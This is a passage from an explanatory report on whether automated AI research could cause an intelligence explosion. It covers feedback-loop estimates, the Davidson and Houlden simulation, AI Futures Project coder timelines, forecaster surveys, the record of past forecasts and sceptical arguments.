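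| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 10-fold estimate covers every kind of software improvement, including improvements made after a model's main training run. If the estimate is right, 9% would be enough.

Converting the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported into research effort cuts the 9% to about 5%. The 9% is also an average, and most of the gain came late. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite an Anthropic survey from September 2025 with a median uplift of 1.25-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more than four fifths of the rise to fourfold therefore came in the next seven months, although the earlier survey covered only 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent.

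This supports the steeper of the earlier calculations, in which all the uplift came with the last eight points and each point added about 10% to research effort. If the staff overestimated their uplift by half, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, each point would have added about 7%. So by spring 2026 the loop was probably too weak to sustain acceleration, unless efficiency was growing much faster than threefold a year.

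Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the middle term without surveys. That term equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for the value of better models relative to more copies. Old and indirect estimates put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. The companies don't publish this share of spending, though the hundredfold rise in AI coding at OpenAI suggests it has grown quickly.

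### How much progress could follow full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research. They assume that a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They also assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

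The simulation goes from one doubling of software to the next. Before automation, a doubling takes three months. The initial speed-up shortens this, and from then on

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. Each doubling of software also lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

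| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for software to improve (factors of ten) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the median values, the second doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the first. Even if r never fell, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. For the pace to double after about five doublings, as Forethought guesses, r would have to be about 3 with the same p.

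The results count years of *overall* AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress takes six years of software progress. A company could achieve that in one year by keeping software progress at six times its recent rate, with no further acceleration. The last column of the next table shows how often the random draws would reach each result if the initial speed-up held steady.

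| Progress achieved | Simulation | Initial speed-up holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The two columns are almost the same for a full year, apparently because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly balance. The main result, a roughly 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, therefore depends mostly on the size of the initial jump. The feedback loop matters much more for the chance of an extremely fast burst of progress.

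Davidson and Houlden had some evidence about the initial jump, but nobody has observed anything like it. Five AI researchers they cite guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, which Davidson and Houlden converted into a typical software speed-up of 10. Asking about each source of speed-up separately gave 28, and a simple economic formula gave 15. They chose a median of 8, lower than all three estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

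The median r of 1.2 is also less certain than it looks. Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and raise it to about 4, because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, and because the estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 1.2, mainly because compute would stop growing and ideas would have become harder to find by the time AI took over the research. Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are large enough on their own to move r across the threshold of 1.

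They also assume that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experimental compute is exactly 1. If σ were 0.71, the figure for manufacturing, software progress could reach at most just under six times today's pace, so three years' progress in one would be impossible without more compute.

### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden call the room for improvement a "massive remaining uncertainty". Like Eth and Davidson, they start by comparing AI training with the human brain. They assume a training run of 10²⁸ operations, allow for errors on both sides, and estimate that matching the brain's efficiency would bring a 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold gain.

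They then list ways in which software could do better than the brain:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 |
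| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Copies that share thoughts directly | 3 to 10 |

These gains multiply to between about 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives their total of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

Multiplying seven guesses that are each moderately optimistic gives an enormous total. For comparison, the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is just under three factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden admit that they know of no historical gain close to what they project. But the limits affect the chance of fitting three years of progress into one less than they affect the chance of fitting in ten. They think fitting in thirty would take either a gain of about 30 factors of ten or an entirely new approach to AI.

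Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold rise in effective compute, about six years of progress at the recent rate, would allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, who would think four times as fast and be much more capable. By this guess, a company that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million superhuman ones.

Davidson and Houlden think their simulation could overestimate or underestimate progress. Progress might stall soon after full automation, or superhuman AI might discover kinds of improvement that past trends don't reflect.

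### When AI might take over the research

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model covers the years both before and after full automation. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI must then match people at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, before it can do all the research.

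The model grew out of the group's work on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research by 2027. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) compares the old and new versions using Eli Lifland's estimates. With median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from modeling a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone. The old version had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and had a bug. Adding experimental compute, which the old version had ignored, accounted for about another year.

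The new version also gives weaker support for an explosion. If research taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, and doublings would get shorter in 38% of simulations. This test leaves out growth in compute and further gains from automated coding, so the full model accelerates more often. Like Tadepalli's 49%, the 38% is a share of plausible inputs, not the probability of an explosion.

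The December version relied on METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing one input, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move that date from 2028 to 2049. METR's model uses 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the December version.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. A simple version takes three inputs, for which Daniel Kokotajlo's medians are:

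- AI currently makes engineers twice as fast at coding, an uplift of 2.
- The gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubles every five months.
- The automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20.

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Changing the first two inputs gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Months for the gain to double | Automated coder |
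|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | spring 2028 |
| 1.5 | 5 | autumn 2028 |
| 2 | 10 | early 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 | spring 2030 |

Even an uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, delays the date by only about two years. However, the doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, and Kokotajlo lengthened it after consulting other researchers. If people overestimated their own speed more as they grew more enthusiastic about the tools, the true trend could be slower.

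The same inputs suggest that automated coding would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If the leading models gain 15 index points a year, as Lifland and colleagues assume, each point on Kokotajlo's trend adds about 5% to coding speed at an uplift of 2 and just over 10% at an uplift of 20. Both are below the 15% threshold, and research as a whole would speed up by less because coding is only part of it. To reach the threshold, AI would also have to get better at the rest of research or r would have to be well above 1.

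Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that all three methods give similar dates for the automated coder. The methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs and all three rely on the same projection of AI capabilities. But their agreement does show that the forecast no longer depends on how one interprets very long time horizons.

The December model pushed his forecasts later, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again, but it also added the time needed to train new models, which slows progress after full automation. The dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so any government intervention would make the dates later.

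The forecasters adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for unknown problems. In December, Lifland raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chips and the wider economy.

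### What experts and superforecasters expect

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

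The question counts acceleration from any cause, including higher spending, though both groups thought a sharp rise in physical compute was unlikely. The period has to end before 2029, so an acceleration that began in late 2028 would count only if it were extremely fast. A forecaster could therefore give a low answer and still expect an intelligence explosion in the 2030s.

The groups largely agreed on what would change their minds. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median forecast would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. If AI beat people on day-long research tasks, the forecasts would hardly change, because many participants already expected AI to do so by 2027. The groups disagreed more about what would follow if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold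 acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained very doubtful.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark of Anthropic made a more confident forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. This doesn't contradict the survey, which asked about acceleration rather than automation. An AI could be capable of building its successor without building it three times as fast, and the company might also be slow to let it try.

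The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so it is better evidence of where people disagree than of the true probability. The participants also answered before AI systems were doing much of the research at leading companies.

### How past forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics,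 by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

Following AI closely did not prevent the same mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR reviewed their predictions for 2026 about a month after making them and already found the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

The most aggressive forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress, though by a smaller margin. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. By their own grading, their biggest error was expecting AI to become a much more important issue to the public than it has.

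This record is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8%. However, the forecasts Todd scored mostly concern benchmarks and revenue, which can rise quickly because companies spend more or adopt a new training method. Nobody has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions, and someone who correctly predicted a high mathematics score may still be wrong about whether AI research will speed itself up.

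### Doubts about progress and doubts about its effects

Sceptics of faster AI progress mostly accept that a feedback loop exists but expect something to weaken it. Ord, who showed that a minimum length for each round would rule out infinite growth, considers an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software-only explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. That is just over three doublings, too few to speed progress up much under any of the estimates above.

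Politics could also interrupt the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If progress still depends on more compute, such cancellations would slow both AI research and the use of AI elsewhere.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Their main claim is that AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance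 on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which would leave people with much of the work in most organisations.

Evidence of faster AI progress, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, therefore does little to refute them. Evidence that companies change slowly, such as the survey of executives mentioned earlier, also does little to show that AI research won't accelerate.

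METR's pilot survey asked superforecasters and experts how likely four extreme events were, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap didn't close. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AI with general human abilities, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied such AI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

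The argument from slow adoption is strongest for effects that need the cooperation of many organisations, such as higher productivity across the economy. It is weaker for harm that a few people or AI systems could cause by themselves. For example, a criminal group that uses AI to find security flaws doesn't have to wait for its victims to adopt the technology. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. If three years of progress in AI capabilities happened in one year, the organisations building that resilience would have a third as much time to prepare for each new level of AI.
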